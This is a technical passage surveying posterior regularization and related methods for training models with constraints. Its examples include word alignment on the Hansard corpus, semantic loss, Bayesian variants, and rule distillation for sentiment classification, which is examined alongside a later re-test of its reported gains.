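Word alignment is a demanding test of the loop because the model has no parameter that could express the constraint directly. Ganchev and his co-authors used a hidden Markov model that produces a French sentence one word at a time, translating each word from an English word or, if it has no counterpart, from a "null" word. The model has probabilities for each translation and for each jump between positions in the English sentence. Each French word aligns with at most one English word, but an English word can align with any number of French words.

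With this freedom, ordinary EM turns rare words into garbage collectors, as it did with "convivial" in the Spanish example. In one English-French sentence pair, it linked "schism" to its counterpart "rupture" but also to "provoquer", which translates "causing". Rare words typically received four or five links each. In this corpus, words that occurred fewer than five times made up 6.5% of the English text and 7.7% of the French.

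The researchers tried two constraints. The first requires that each English word have at most one French partner on average:

E_q[ number of French words linked to English word j ] ≤ 1, for every j

In hand-made alignments of this corpus, 98% of the unambiguous links are one-to-one.

The second constraint, symmetry, applies to two models trained together, one for each direction of translation, and requires both to give every possible link the same probability. Its features are like those used to make two classifiers agree, but there is one for each possible link instead of one for each label. *Better Alignments = Better Translations?* (Ganchev, Graça and Taskar, 2008) describes the projection. If the first model gives a link more probability than the second, the program lowers the translation probability used for that link in the first model and raises it in the second, then recomputes both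 alignments. The symmetry constraint implies the one-to-one constraint, because one model allows each French word only one partner and the other allows each English word only one.

The training data were 100,000 sentence pairs from the Hansard corpus, the English and French proceedings of the Canadian parliament. With ordinary EM, the model's translation probabilities for an English or French word had an average entropy of 2.0 to 2.6 bits, depending on the direction, which is equivalent to choosing evenly among four to six translations. With the one-to-one constraint, the entropy fell to 0.6 bits in both directions, equivalent to about one and a half translations. The constraint applied only to q, but fitting the model to q also concentrated the probabilities in the translation table.

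Low entropy could also mean that the model was confidently wrong, so the comparison with hand-made alignments matters more. In the 2010 alignment study by Graça and colleagues, the share of one-to-one links in English-French rose from 78% to 97.3% with the constraint in training and prediction, close to the 98.1% in the human version. The symmetry constraint raised the overlap between the two directions from 48% to 89.9%. The 2008 paper reported the effect of symmetry on the alignment error rate, which combines precision and recall and is better when lower:

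| Direction | Ordinary EM | With symmetry constraint |
|---|---|---|
| English to French | 15.35 | 7.01 |
| French to English | 14.45 | 6.80 |
| English to Spanish | 28.20 | 19.86 |
| Spanish to English | 27.54 | 19.18 |

The improvement was consistent with the diagnosis of rare words. In the 2010 study, precision on rare words rose by up to 50 percentage points, while recall fell slightly because some of their links moved to the null word. In the 2008 paper, recall on common words improved because they regained partners that rare words had been taking, and precision changed little.

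Across six language pairs in both directions, the constraints raised precision by 10% to 15% over the same model without them, at equal recall. The constrained model also beat IBM Model 4, a more complex model that many translation systems used at the time, in nine of the 12 cases. The gains were 20% to 30% on small corpora, compared with 15% on a million sentence pairs. Translation improved less consistently. In the 2008 paper, BLEU, a score for similarity to human translations, rose by at least a quarter of a point in ten of 12 cases, and by more than one point in four of those.

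The one-to-one assumption is not always right. For English-Portuguese, the constraint raised the share of one-to-one links from 84.7% to 95.8%, compared with 90.8% in the human alignments. In a Hansard sentence, ordinary EM linked "met" to all of "séance est ouverte" and missed the link between "House" and "séance". The constraints restored that link but weakened the correct one between "met" and the two words "est ouverte". Symmetry caused a different mistake in the sentence about a schism. The English word "internal" had no French counterpart, but the two models both linked it to "le", when both words should have been linked to null.

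### Predicting with the model or with its projection

After training, a designer can predict with the model's own distribution, p_θ, or project each prediction and use the result, q. Only q is sure to meet the constraint on a new input, but computing it requires a new search for λ for each prediction.

The Hansard experiment separated the two effects by training with and without constraints, and then predicting with and without a projection. Training with either constraint clearly improved the alignments, even when p_θ made the predictions without a projection. Projecting at prediction time always improved them further, though Graça and colleagues describe this gain as small.

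The one-to-one constraint gave better alignments when applied only in training than when applied only at prediction time, while the symmetry constraint had more effect at prediction time than in training. This is probably because the one-to-one constraint gradually improves the translation table during training. Once rare words lose their extra links in some sentences, common words get better translation probabilities in all of them. A projection at prediction time can only rearrange the links within one sentence, using the table learned by ordinary EM. Disagreement between two trained models is easier to fix at prediction time, since each model can correct some of the other's mistakes. Averaging the two models' link probabilities, a common way to combine them, also narrowed the gap between ordinary and constrained training.

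For some constraints, q isn't available at prediction time. The parser trained through English translations has to parse sentences that have no translation, so Ganchev and his co-authors predicted with p_θ. They also used p_θ for the tagger with few tags per word, because its constraint covers a whole corpus and a test corpus of another size might need a different penalty, which they did not want to tune separately. For word alignment and for the two classifiers that should agree, the new input contains everything the constraint requires, and predicting with q worked better.

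In *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints* (2023), Wang, He and colleagues compare the choices theoretically and give conditions for each. Their constraints are strict rules that permit only certain labels for each input, and a rule may sometimes forbid the correct label. To apply a rule at prediction time, they multiply the probability of every forbidden label by e^(−μ) and rescale. This is the formula for q with a feature that is 1 for forbidden labels, except that the designer fixes one μ for all inputs instead of solving for λ.

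Let V be the probability that the model gives to forbidden labels on average, and V* the share of inputs whose correct label is forbidden. Wang and colleagues proved that some positive μ lowers the model's cross-entropy loss if and only if V is greater than V*. The loss falls by at least

V(1 − e^(−μ)) − μV*

With V = 0.10 and V* = 0.02, setting μ to 1 guarantees a gain of 0.043 nats. At μ = 5, the bound is slightly below zero, so it no longer guarantees a gain. Forbidding the labels outright would make the loss infinite, because 2% of the correct answers would get zero probability. A penalty could also help ordinary EM on Hansard, because 22% of its links broke the one-to-one pattern, compared with 2% in human alignments.

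Using a rule in training as well can remove this advantage. The training penalty in this analysis is ρ times the probability of forbidden labels, and a larger ρ leads to a smaller V. If the rule is sometimes wrong and ρ is at least 1 / (V* − V_min), where V_min is the lowest V the model could reach, applying the rule again at prediction time can't help and may do harm. With V* = 0.02 and V_min = 0, the threshold is ρ = 50. The exact threshold doesn't carry over to posterior regularization, which uses a different penalty and constrains averages instead of imposing strict rules. But the result is still a reason to test on held-out data whether constraints should be used in both training and prediction, even though using them in both worked for word alignment.

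There is also a way to train specifically for prediction with q. If a rule is always correct and the designer will always enforce it strictly, the loss on the projected prediction for a correct label y* is

−log q(y*) = −log p_θ(y* | x) + log P_θ(permitted labels | x)

The second term is lower when the model puts more probability on forbidden labels. Minimizing this loss therefore doesn't train the model to follow the rule, because the projection enforces it. Wang and his co-authors proved that, with unlimited data, training this way does at least as well as training normally and adding the rule afterwards. But the resulting model must always be used with the projection. Posterior regularization instead trains p_θ to approximate q, so the Bulgarian parser, for example, doesn't need English translations after training.

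## How related methods apply the constraint

Posterior regularization requires q to meet the constraint and trains the model to stay close to q. Other methods put the penalty on the model's own distribution, on a single labelling, or on a distribution over whole models. This choice affects how much computation each training step takes and how likely the trained model is to satisfy the constraint when it predicts without a projection.

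With penalized slack, the standard objective subtracts this amount from L(θ):

min_q [ KL(q ‖ p_θ) + σ‖E_q[φ] − b‖ ]

where p_θ is short for p_θ(y | x). For a one-sided constraint such as "at least one verb", the norm counts only violations.

### Penalizing the model's own averages

Generalized expectation criteria, which Mann and McCallum developed from 2007 onwards, use no q. The objective is

L(θ) − σ‖E_{p_θ}[φ] − b‖

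The tagger's expected number of verbs in "Dogs bark" is 0.44, which is 0.56 short of the required one verb, so the penalty is 0.56σ. If the penalty reaches zero, the model itself meets the requirement.

Generalized expectation suits a designer who knows a few averages but wants a model with many features. Bellare, Druck and McCallum (2012), in *Alternating Projections for Learning with Expectation Constraints*, give the example of sorting documents about IBM and Mac computers. The designer might estimate that 95% of documents containing "windows" are about IBM. A classifier with parameters only for such words could not judge a document that contains none of them. The method therefore trains a classifier that uses every word, adjusting all its weights until the predictions match the estimate.

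It finds the other useful words through the gradient. In a log-linear model, which scores each output with a weighted sum of features f, the average changes with the weights as follows:

∂E_{p_θ}[φ] / ∂θ = E_{p_θ}[f φ] − E_{p_θ}[f] E_{p_θ}[φ]

This is the covariance between the model's features and the constraint feature, so a word that often appears alongside "windows" gets a larger adjustment than one that rarely does.

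In a sequence tagger, a label at one end of a sentence can covary with a label at the other end, so computing the gradient requires joint probabilities for distant positions. For a conditional random field with |Y| labels and a sentence of n words, ordinary inference takes time proportional to n|Y|². According to Bellare and colleagues, the gradient takes time proportional to n|Y|³, or n|Y|⁴ if the constraint concerns pairs of neighbouring labels. With 11 labels, that is 11 or 121 times as much computation as ordinary inference.

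Introducing an auxiliary distribution q avoids the covariance and leads back to the objective of posterior regularization. In ten comparisons on text classification, training with q was significantly better in three and generalized expectation was significantly better in two. A harder task was to divide apartment advertisements into fields such as rent and size without labelled examples. With the same constraints, training with q got 61.2% of words correct, against 66.6% for generalized expectation. Adding a requirement that 90% of neighbouring words share a field raised the result with q to 68.1%. Training with q could use this requirement without the n|Y|⁴ calculation that generalized expectation would have needed.

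### Treating the bound as a noisy observation

Learning from measurements, which Liang, Jordan and Klein proposed in 2009, starts from a different idea. Every sentence has a true labelling, and therefore a true number of verbs, but the designer sees only a noisy measurement b of that number. Write p_N(b; φ) for the probability density of measuring b when the true value is φ. The objective is

L(θ) + log E_{p_θ}[ p_N(b; φ(x, y)) ]

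Liang and his co-authors used "box noise", which spreads the measurement evenly within a fixed distance of the true value. Suppose the measured number of verbs in "Dogs bark" is 1.5 and the box extends 0.5 in each direction. Only taggings with one or two verbs are compatible with that measurement. The density inside the box is 1, so the added term is the log of those taggings' total probability, log 0.4 = −0.92.

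This is also the penalty for the strict rule that every tagging must contain a verb. The noise model tests each tagging separately, before any averaging, which makes the objective intractable for most structured models.

Ganchev and colleagues showed which approximations connect this objective to the others. Moving the average inside the noise model gives log p_N(b; E_{p_θ}[φ]), which is generalized expectation. With Gaussian noise, this becomes a penalty on the squared distance between the average and the target. Moving the average is exact when the model puts all its probability on one labelling, but otherwise it can change the objective greatly. For example, with box noise, the tagger's average of 0.44 lies outside the permitted range of 1 to 2, so the penalty is infinite.

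Replacing the model's average with the average under a nearby q, and charging for the divergence between them, turns generalized expectation into posterior regularization. There is also a direct route from measurements, which shows where the strict rule becomes an average one. If q can be any distribution, then

log E_{p_θ}[ p_N(b; φ) ] = max_q ( E_q[ log p_N(b; φ) ] − KL(q ‖ p_θ) )

So far, q must still give zero probability to every tagging without a verb. The approximation comes from replacing E_q[log p_N(b; φ)] with log p_N(b; E_q[φ]). When log p_N is concave in φ, as it is for box and Gaussian noise, this replacement never lowers the value, by Jensen's inequality. Now q can include taggings without verbs if other taggings have enough verbs to compensate, and the penalty falls from 0.92 to 0.40.

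### Training on one best labelling

Restricting q to a single labelling gives constraint-driven learning, which Chang, Ratinov and Roth had introduced in 2007. For each unlabelled input, the algorithm looks for the labelling that minimizes

−log p_θ(y | x) + σ‖φ(x, y) − b‖

and then trains on it as if it were correct. For "Dogs bark", a σ below log 2, or 0.69, selects noun-noun and a higher one selects noun-verb. There is nothing in between, whereas the projection shifts probability gradually as σ grows.

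| Method | What the constraint applies to | Penalty subtracted from L(θ) | "Dogs bark" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from measurements | Each labelling under p_θ | −log E_{p_θ}[p_N(b; φ)] | 0.92 |
| Generalized expectation | The average under p_θ | σ‖E_{p_θ}[φ] − b‖ | 0.56σ |
| Posterior regularization | The average under q | min_q [KL(q ‖ p_θ) + σ‖E_q[φ] − b‖] | 0.40 |
| Constraint-driven learning | One labelling | min_y [−log p_θ(y) + σ‖φ(y) − b‖] | 1.20 |

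The values of 0.40 and 1.20 assume a σ high enough to rule out violations.

With a single labelling, the algorithm can use almost any rule, because it only has to check candidates against it. Chang and his co-authors used beam search, which keeps a short list of promising partial labellings, and in one variant trained on several of the best candidates with equal weight. But this training ignores how uncertain the model was. Perdikis, Leeb and colleagues also object, in *Context-aware learning for finite mixture models* (2015), that the method needs some labelled examples to start from and has many settings to tune.

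Bellare and colleagues compared their method with constraint-driven learning on splitting bibliographic references into fields such as author, title and date. One of their rules, that each field appears at most once, depends on the whole sequence. They estimated averages under q by random sampling, but the trained model could predict without sampling. With five labelled references, their method got 74.6% of words right and constraint-driven learning got 71.0%. With 300, the figures were 94.8% and 88.2%.

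The comparison makes q look somewhat better than it is, because Bellare and his co-authors used a conditional random field with rich input features, while Chang and his co-authors used a hidden Markov model. Trained on the 300 references alone, with no constraints, the conditional random field already scored 94.0%, so most of the gap at that size comes from the choice of model. The constraints mattered more with five references, where the conditional random field scored 62.2% without them.

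### Penalties on a network's output probabilities

Backpropagation removes much of the reason for avoiding a direct penalty. When a program computes a number from the model's parameters in differentiable steps, backpropagation finds the gradient by applying the chain rule backwards through those steps. This takes only a small constant multiple of the original work, however many parameters there are. Backpropagating through the forward-backward algorithm would give the gradient for generalized expectation without computing the joint probabilities of distant labels. Ganchev and colleagues noted in 2010 that faster algorithms might be possible, but the implementations of generalized expectation at the time were much slower than posterior regularization. For a neural classifier, the designer only has to add the penalty to the loss.

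Semantic loss applies this to logical rules. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, treat a network's outputs as independent yes-or-no variables with probabilities p_i, and define the loss for a rule α as

−log Σ_{y satisfies α} Π_{i: y_i = 1} p_i Π_{i: y_i = 0} (1 − p_i)

The sum is the probability that independent draws from the outputs satisfy the rule. If the two words have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3 of being verbs, and the rule is that exactly one is a verb, the sum is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38 and the loss is 0.97. The loss has derivatives of −1.05 for the first probability and −1.58 for the second, so gradient descent raises both, the second faster. Once the second probability passes 0.5, the derivative for the first changes sign and training starts to lower the first probability, so the network ends up predicting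 that only the second word is a verb.

For a strict rule, penalizing p_θ and penalizing q come to the same thing. The closest distribution that obeys the rule is p_θ with the forbidden outputs removed and the rest rescaled, and its divergence from p_θ is −log P_θ(α), which is the semantic loss. The gradients match too:

∇( −log P_θ(α) ) = −E_q[ ∇ log p_θ(y | x) ]

The right-hand side is the gradient for training on q as a fixed soft label. One step of backpropagation is therefore equivalent to projecting and then taking one small fitting step. The same is true for a constraint on an average, but the program must first search for λ.

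A strict rule is difficult to apply because the sum can have up to 2ⁿ terms for n outputs. Xu and colleagues compile the rule into a circuit of AND and OR gates, then replace AND with multiplication and OR with addition. Evaluating the circuit on the probabilities gives P_θ(α), and a backward pass gives the gradient. Both take time proportional to the size of the circuit. *Neuro-symbolic learning over OWL 2 DL via consequence-based compilation to differentiable circuits* (2026) takes the same approach to ontologies, which are formal descriptions of how concepts relate. The program compiles each ontology once and evaluates the circuit at every training step.

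However, a compact circuit may be impractical to produce. Compilation is at least NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every rule. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) reports that existing compilers cannot produce a manageable circuit for a 9 × 9 Sudoku in reasonable time. Text generators pose a further problem because each word depends on the ones before it. *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (2023) handles this by computing the penalty on a simpler distribution centred on a sample from the model.

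### What semantic loss adds

Xu and colleagues got a large gain from a seemingly trivial rule, that each image belongs to exactly one class. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network trained with 100 labelled images reached 78.5% accuracy. Adding unlabelled images and applying the rule to them raised this to 98.4%.

A softmax output already obeys this rule because it is a distribution over single classes, so posterior regularization would not penalize it. Semantic loss does penalize it, because it treats the class probabilities as independent. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.69, while 0.88 and 0.12 give 0.24, so training favours confident predictions. Penalizing the entropy of the predictions, which also favours confidence but uses no logic, gave 96.3%. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from confidence on unlabelled images. When every image was labelled, semantic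 loss made almost no difference.

The logical constraint had a larger effect when the network had to find the shortest path through a 4 × 4 grid with some connections missing. The share of outputs that formed a valid path between the right endpoints rose from 7.0% to 69.9%, and the share that were entirely correct rose from 5.6% to 28.5%. About three in five valid paths were still wrong. Accuracy on individual connections fell slightly, from 85.9% to 83.1%.

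A network that treats its outputs as independent can fully satisfy "exactly one verb" only by being certain about both words, even if the evidence for each is equal. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) defends the independence assumption, using two networks that read images of a red and a green traffic light. Each pair of training images is labelled by whether it satisfies the rule "at most one light is on". When it doesn't, the loss is −log(1 − P_θ(α)), which trains both networks to predict "on". These labels supply information that the rule alone does not.

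Later work also varies how strictly to apply a rule that may be wrong. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models translate written descriptions into logical rules, then used the rules either in semantic loss or in a final layer that removes forbidden outputs from every prediction. If a rule mistakenly excludes a correct answer, the layer can never predict it, whereas semantic loss only biases training against it. *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies* (2026) suggests giving the loss a small weight when the knowledge is noisy. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) gives individual statements their own weights. Violating a statement multiplies an output's score by an exponential factor instead of setting it to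 zero, which is the same kind of reweighting that produces q.

### Constraints on a distribution over models

All these methods train a single setting of the parameters. Bayesian inference keeps a distribution over settings, and regularized Bayesian inference, or RegBayes, constrains that distribution. Zhu, Chen and Xing (2012), in *Bayesian Inference with Posterior Regularization and applications to Infinite Latent SVMs*, start from the fact that the ordinary Bayesian posterior p(θ | D), given data D, is itself the solution to a minimization problem. They add constraints to that problem:

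min_{q(θ), ξ} KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ | D)) + U(ξ), subject to E_{q(θ)}[ψ(θ; D)] ≤ ξ

Here ψ measures how far a model violates a requirement on the data, and U is the penalty for slack. The solution again multiplies each original probability by an exponential factor, but these are now probabilities of models instead of outputs.

Suppose Bayesian inference gives two taggers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and their expected verb counts for "Dogs bark" are 0.44 and 1.4. Requiring an expected count of one, averaged over both taggers, raises the second tagger's probability to 0.58 but leaves the taggers themselves unchanged. The first tagger, used alone, would still have an expected count of 0.44.

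If ψ depends only on the model, the constraint amounts to a different prior. If ψ also depends on the data, there may be no prior and likelihood that would give the same posterior under Bayes' rule. Zhu and colleagues present this as extra flexibility, but warn that the resulting posteriors might be inconsistent, meaning they might not converge on the right model as data accumulate.

Huang, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *Posterior Regularized Bayesian Neural Network Incorporating Soft and Hard Knowledge Constraints*, apply the idea to neural networks, whose individual weights have no meaning that an expert could describe in a prior. They score a prediction 0 if it satisfies the requirement and below 0 if it does not. The average score can then be 0 only if essentially every network in the distribution complies, so constraining the average enforces a strict rule. A designer can also cap the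 probability of a violation. The optimizer adjusts the multiplier for each strict constraint during training, so the designer does not have to weight these constraints by hand.

A more recent method also learns how far to trust each constraint. In *Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference*, Marsh, Chachuat and del Rio Chanona (2026) trained a network to predict the voltages and heat flows of a simulated battery. They treated two physical laws as noisy observations, much as in learning from measurements, and estimated the noise together with the network's weights. Adding the laws left accuracy about the same but reduced the median violation by a factor of more than 100 for the voltage law and more than 10,000 for the energy balance.

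Marsh and colleagues conclude that the network can learn how strictly to enforce each law. Their evidence is good in the case of the voltage law, where the estimated noise became very small. For the energy balance, the logarithm of the noise variance had a prior mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and ended at −1.99 and 1.00, so the network apparently learned almost nothing from the data about how strictly to enforce that law.

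### Whether the model follows q

In *Prediction-Constrained Training for Semi-Supervised Mixture and Topic Models*, Hughes, Weiner and colleagues (2017) object that posterior regularization can let q satisfy a constraint while the model violates it. They consider models that explain data x, such as a medical history, through a hidden variable h, such as a cluster of similar patients, and use h to predict a label y. Posterior regularization could require a small average prediction error under q(h). During training, however, q can use the known label to choose the cluster. A new patient has no label, so the prediction depends on p_θ(h | x).

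If the error is −log p_θ(y | h), they show that a multiplier λ on the constraint has the same effect as repeating each label λ times in the data. The extra copies push the model towards clusters that predict the label well, but not towards clusters that are easy to recognize from x. Hughes and colleagues make the same criticism of topic models in the RegBayes family, after replacing the distribution over parameters with a single set of values.

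Their smallest example has six points on a line, at positions 1 to 6, with positive labels at 2, 4 and 5. With many copies of the labels, a model with two bell-shaped clusters puts the positive points in one and the negative points in the other. These clusters overlap so much that the model misclassifies two points when given only the positions. The log-probabilities of the correct labels then add up to −3.51. A narrow cluster around 4 and 5 and a wide one for the rest would misclassify only one point and raise the total to −2.66.

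The KL term penalizes q for moving away from p_θ(h | x), a point Hughes and colleagues overlook when they say the two do not have to stay close. In the overlapping solution, q assigns each point to the cluster for its label with near certainty. The divergence for each point is therefore about −log p_θ(y | x), so the objective includes the full log loss of the model's predictions, 3.51 nats in total.

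This divergence penalty competes with log p_θ(x). Training can increase the divergence by one nat if doing so raises log p_θ(x) by more than one nat. When x is a document of several hundred words and y is a single yes or no, log p_θ(x) can easily dominate. Raising λ only makes the constraint on q stricter. A larger weight on the divergence would address the problem directly, but the standard algorithm doesn't allow a weight above 1.

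A designer can use Pinsker's inequality to limit how much q and the model can disagree. The probabilities they give to any event differ by at most √(KL/2). If the divergence is 0.02 nats for an input, their averages of a feature between 0 and 1 differ by at most 0.1. In the six-point example, the mean divergence is 0.585 nats, so the bound is 0.54, which guarantees very little.

The objection is weaker for classifiers and other discriminative models, whose objective has no log p_θ(x) term to trade off against the divergence. The parsers trained through English translations are a partial test, since q used English links that were missing at prediction time. The constraint helped the discriminative parser more than the generative one, which is consistent with the objection, although the parsers also differed in other ways. Word alignment is a more favourable case because the one-to-one constraint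 uses no information that is missing at prediction time. Training with that constraint improved the generative model's own alignments.

Hughes and colleagues' alternative puts the penalty on the distribution that will make the predictions. Prediction-constrained training maximizes

log p_θ(x) + λ log p_θ(y | x)

with λ above 1, so that predicting the label counts for more than it would in the joint likelihood. In a test with 350 points and two clusters, copying the labels failed to give good predictions at any weight, while this objective did better once λ was large enough. Computing p_θ(y | x) means summing over the hidden variable. That takes one term per cluster in a mixture model, but their topic models required an approximation.

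## Training neural classifiers with rules

The best-known use of posterior regularization with neural networks is the 2016 method of Hu and colleagues, which trains a classifier on labelled examples and a few logical rules at the same time. In their main experiment, the classifier labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In a sentence of the form "A but B", such as "the plot is thin but the acting is superb", the part after "but" usually determines the overall sentiment, so the rule is that the whole sentence should have the same sentiment as B.

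### Turning the rule into a number

A network doesn't declare clause B positive or negative. It gives a probability, so a rule about B can't simply be true or false. Hu and colleagues used soft logic, in which every statement has a truth value between 0 and 1:

not A = 1 − A

A or B = min(A + B, 1)

A and B = max(A + B − 1, 0), or alternatively the average of A and B

"A implies B" means "not A, or B", so its truth value is min(1 − A + B, 1).

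The "but" rule averages two implications: if the sentence is positive then clause B is positive, and if clause B is positive then the sentence is positive. Suppose the network gives clause B a probability of 0.9 of being positive. For the label "positive", the first implication has a truth value of 0.9 and the second has 1, so the rule's value is 0.95. For the label "negative", the first implication has a truth value of 1 because its premise is false, and the second has 0.1, so the rule's value is 0.55. A sentence without "but" satisfies the rule completely under either label.

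The network being trained produces the 0.9 from clause B alone. If it misjudges the clause, the rule pushes the prediction for the whole sentence in the wrong direction.

### A strength fixed in advance

Write r(x, y) for the rule's truth value when input x has label y. The constraint asks for an average truth value of 1, with a price C on slack, and each rule has a confidence w that scales its violations. The projection then has the usual exponential form:

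q(y | x) ∝ p_θ(y | x) exp( −C w (1 − r(x, y)) )

The verb constraint required a search for the multiplier, but here the multiplier is always C, as *Learning from Noisy Crowd Labels with Logics* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023) explains. The constraint requires the highest possible truth value, so a larger multiplier always brings q closer to meeting it, unless q is already confined to labels that satisfy the rule completely. The multiplier therefore rises until it reaches C, the cap set by the penalty on slack.

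The designer thus chooses how hard the rule pushes and not how well the predictions must obey it. Take the sentence whose clause B is 0.9 positive, and suppose the network gives the whole sentence only 0.4. Hu and colleagues used C = 6 and w = 1, so the two labels get these weights:

positive: 0.4 × exp(−6 × 0.05) = 0.296

negative: 0.6 × exp(−6 × 0.45) = 0.040

After rescaling, the probability of "positive" is 0.88, and the average truth value has risen from 0.71 to 0.90. The average cannot exceed 0.95, the truth value of the better label.

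For two labels, the formula adds C(s − ½) to the log-odds of "positive", where s is the probability that clause B is positive. In the example this adds 2.4, which multiplies the odds by 11. Even if clause B is certainly positive, the odds are multiplied by only 20, so the projection still favors "negative" if the network gives the whole sentence less than about a 5% chance of being positive.

In a footnote, they mention a "probably more intuitive" variant in which the rule's value is s for "positive" and 1 − s for "negative". This doubles the shift in log-odds, so the example sentence would get 0.99 instead of 0.88.

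A designer can also set a rule's confidence to infinity, which removes every output that breaks the rule. This suits rules with no exceptions, such as those specifying which tags may follow each other.

### Fitting the labels and the teacher

Hu and colleagues call the network the student and its projection the teacher. For each small batch of training examples, the program computes the student's predictions, projects them, and then takes one gradient step on the loss

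(1 − π) ℓ(label, student) + π ℓ(teacher, student)

where ℓ is the cross-entropy and π is the weight on imitating the teacher. In ordinary distillation, the teacher is a finished network that stays fixed. Here it changes with the student after every step.

π starts at zero because a teacher built from an untrained student is unreliable. For sentiment classification, π is 1 − 0.95^t after t passes through the data, which gives 0.40 after ten passes and 0.64 after twenty.

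Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so fitting two targets is the same as fitting their weighted average. Suppose the example sentence is labelled negative. After ten passes, the combined target for "positive" is 0.40 × 0.88 = 0.35, slightly below the student's 0.4, so training still moves the student toward the label. After twenty passes, the target is 0.56, and the same sentence would train the student to predict "positive", contradicting the label.

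For a sentence without "but", the teacher's prediction is identical to the student's, so imitating it adds nothing to the gradient, and increasing π only reduces the label's weight. This applies to most of the data, since only about one sentence in nine in the main dataset has the "A but B" form.

### The reported gains

The main dataset was SST2, which has 6,920 film-review sentences for training and 1,821 for testing. The base model was a small convolutional network, which detects short patterns of words. Hu and colleagues reported that it classified 87.2% of test sentences correctly without the rule. The student trained with the rule scored 88.8%, and projecting its predictions at test time raised this to 89.3%. On two other review datasets, the student gained 0.3 and 0.7 points.

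They also tried other ways of using the rule on SST2. Using only the clause after "but" gave 87.3%, and projecting an ordinary network's predictions after training gave 87.9%. Training a network so that its projected predictions fit the labels gave 88.3%, but the same network scored 85.1% without the projection, lower than the network trained without the rule. On these figures, distillation was the most effective method, and most of its benefit remained when the student predicted without the projection.

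The second task was named entity recognition, in which the network had to find the names of people, places and organizations in news text and mark each word with an entity type and its position in the name. A word inside an organization's name cannot directly follow the start of a person's name, and rules of this kind had infinite confidence. Because they link neighbouring tags, the program computed the projection by dynamic programming, as in a hidden Markov model. Under another rule, entries in a list, such as "1. Juventus, 2. Barcelona", tend to be of the same type. This rule can link distant words, so the program approximated the projection by random sampling.

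| Rules | Student (F1) | Teacher (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.55 | – |
| Tag order | 89.80 | 91.11 |
| Tag order and lists | 89.93 | 91.18 |

Nearly all of the improvement required the projection. The student chooses each tag largely independently, so it has no direct way to keep neighbouring tags consistent. The list rule added little, which is unsurprising because only about 1.7% of the names occurred in lists.

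Hu and colleagues also compared their method with standard posterior regularization, which applied the rule only to unlabelled sentences. With labels for 5% of the SST2 training sentences and a projection at test time, their method scored 82.7% and standard posterior regularization scored 81.5%, a difference of 1.2 points. Without the projection, their method scored 81.7%. They left out the standard method's score without the projection because it was lower.

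### The re-test

An improvement of 1.6 points on SST2 is 29 test sentences. In *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018) trained the base network 100 times on whole sentences, changing only the random starting weights, and its accuracy ranged from 83.5% to 87.2%. A single pair of runs could therefore easily show a gain of 1.6 points, or a loss, by chance.

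They then ran the code that Hu and his co-authors had released, with the same settings and with the labelled phrases that SST2 also provides, and averaged over 100 seeds. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Method | Reported by Hu and colleagues | Average of 100 runs | Average on "A but B" sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 87.2 | 87.66 | 80.25 |
| Distillation only | 88.8 | 87.97 | 82.17 |
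| Projection only | 87.9 | 88.73 | 89.56 |
| Both | 89.3 | 88.77 | 89.13 |

Distillation gained 0.3 points and projection gained 1.1. Once the predictions were projected, training with the rule made almost no difference, and on the "but" sentences it was slightly harmful. The original comparison had found a larger gain from distillation than from projection.

The averages are also consistent with each other, unlike the single runs. "But" sentences make up 11.5% of the test set, so a gain of 9.31 points on them should raise overall accuracy by 1.07 points, which is exactly what the projection achieved. Distillation would have had to raise accuracy on these sentences by about 14 points to add 1.6 points to overall accuracy through them alone, but it raised it by 1.9 points, or roughly four sentences.

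Krishna and colleagues also measured the divergence KL(q ‖ p_θ) on "but" sentences, a more direct test of whether the student had learned the rule. If it had, projecting its predictions should change them less. The average divergence was 0.27 for the ordinary network and 0.26 for the distilled one.

A different change to the network did reduce it. ELMo is a language model that had been trained on a large amount of text, and it represents each word by a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. Replacing the network's fixed word vectors with ELMo's halved the divergence to 0.13, although the training made no use of the rule. These comparisons used labels for whole sentences only, so the scores are lower than in the table above:

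| Network | All sentences | "A but B" sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.98 | 78.69 |
| Ordinary, distilled | 86.11 | 79.04 |
| Ordinary, projected | 86.54 | 83.40 |
| ELMo | 88.89 | 86.51 |
| ELMo, projected | 88.96 | 87.20 |

The gains from ELMo and from projecting the ordinary network were statistically significant, but those from distillation and from projecting the ELMo network were not. About 60% of ELMo's extra correct answers were on sentences with "but" or a negation, which make up about a quarter of the test set. Better word representations apparently gave the network most of the information the rule would have added.

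The rule was also less useful on clear cases. Krishna and colleagues had nine people rate each test sentence that contained "but" or a negation. Many were ambiguous, such as "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", which averaged 0.56 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). When the researchers kept only sentences on which the raters largely agreed, the projection helped less, and on the clearest ones it lowered accuracy. Some of the projection's benefit may therefore come from predicting how SST2's original annotators resolved mixed reviews.

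### Whether the network relies on the right clause

A classifier can also get a "but" sentence right for the wrong reason, for instance because clause A contains a negative word. *PERCY* (Gupta, Bouadjenek and Robles-Kelly, 2023) tries to measure this with explanation methods, which estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction. A sentence counts as a success only if the classifier gets it right, the words in the correct clause contributed more on average, and the difference is statistically significant. The paper tests 40 classifiers, half of them distilled with the rule, on SST2 and a set of tweets, and also includes sentences with "yet", "though" and "while".

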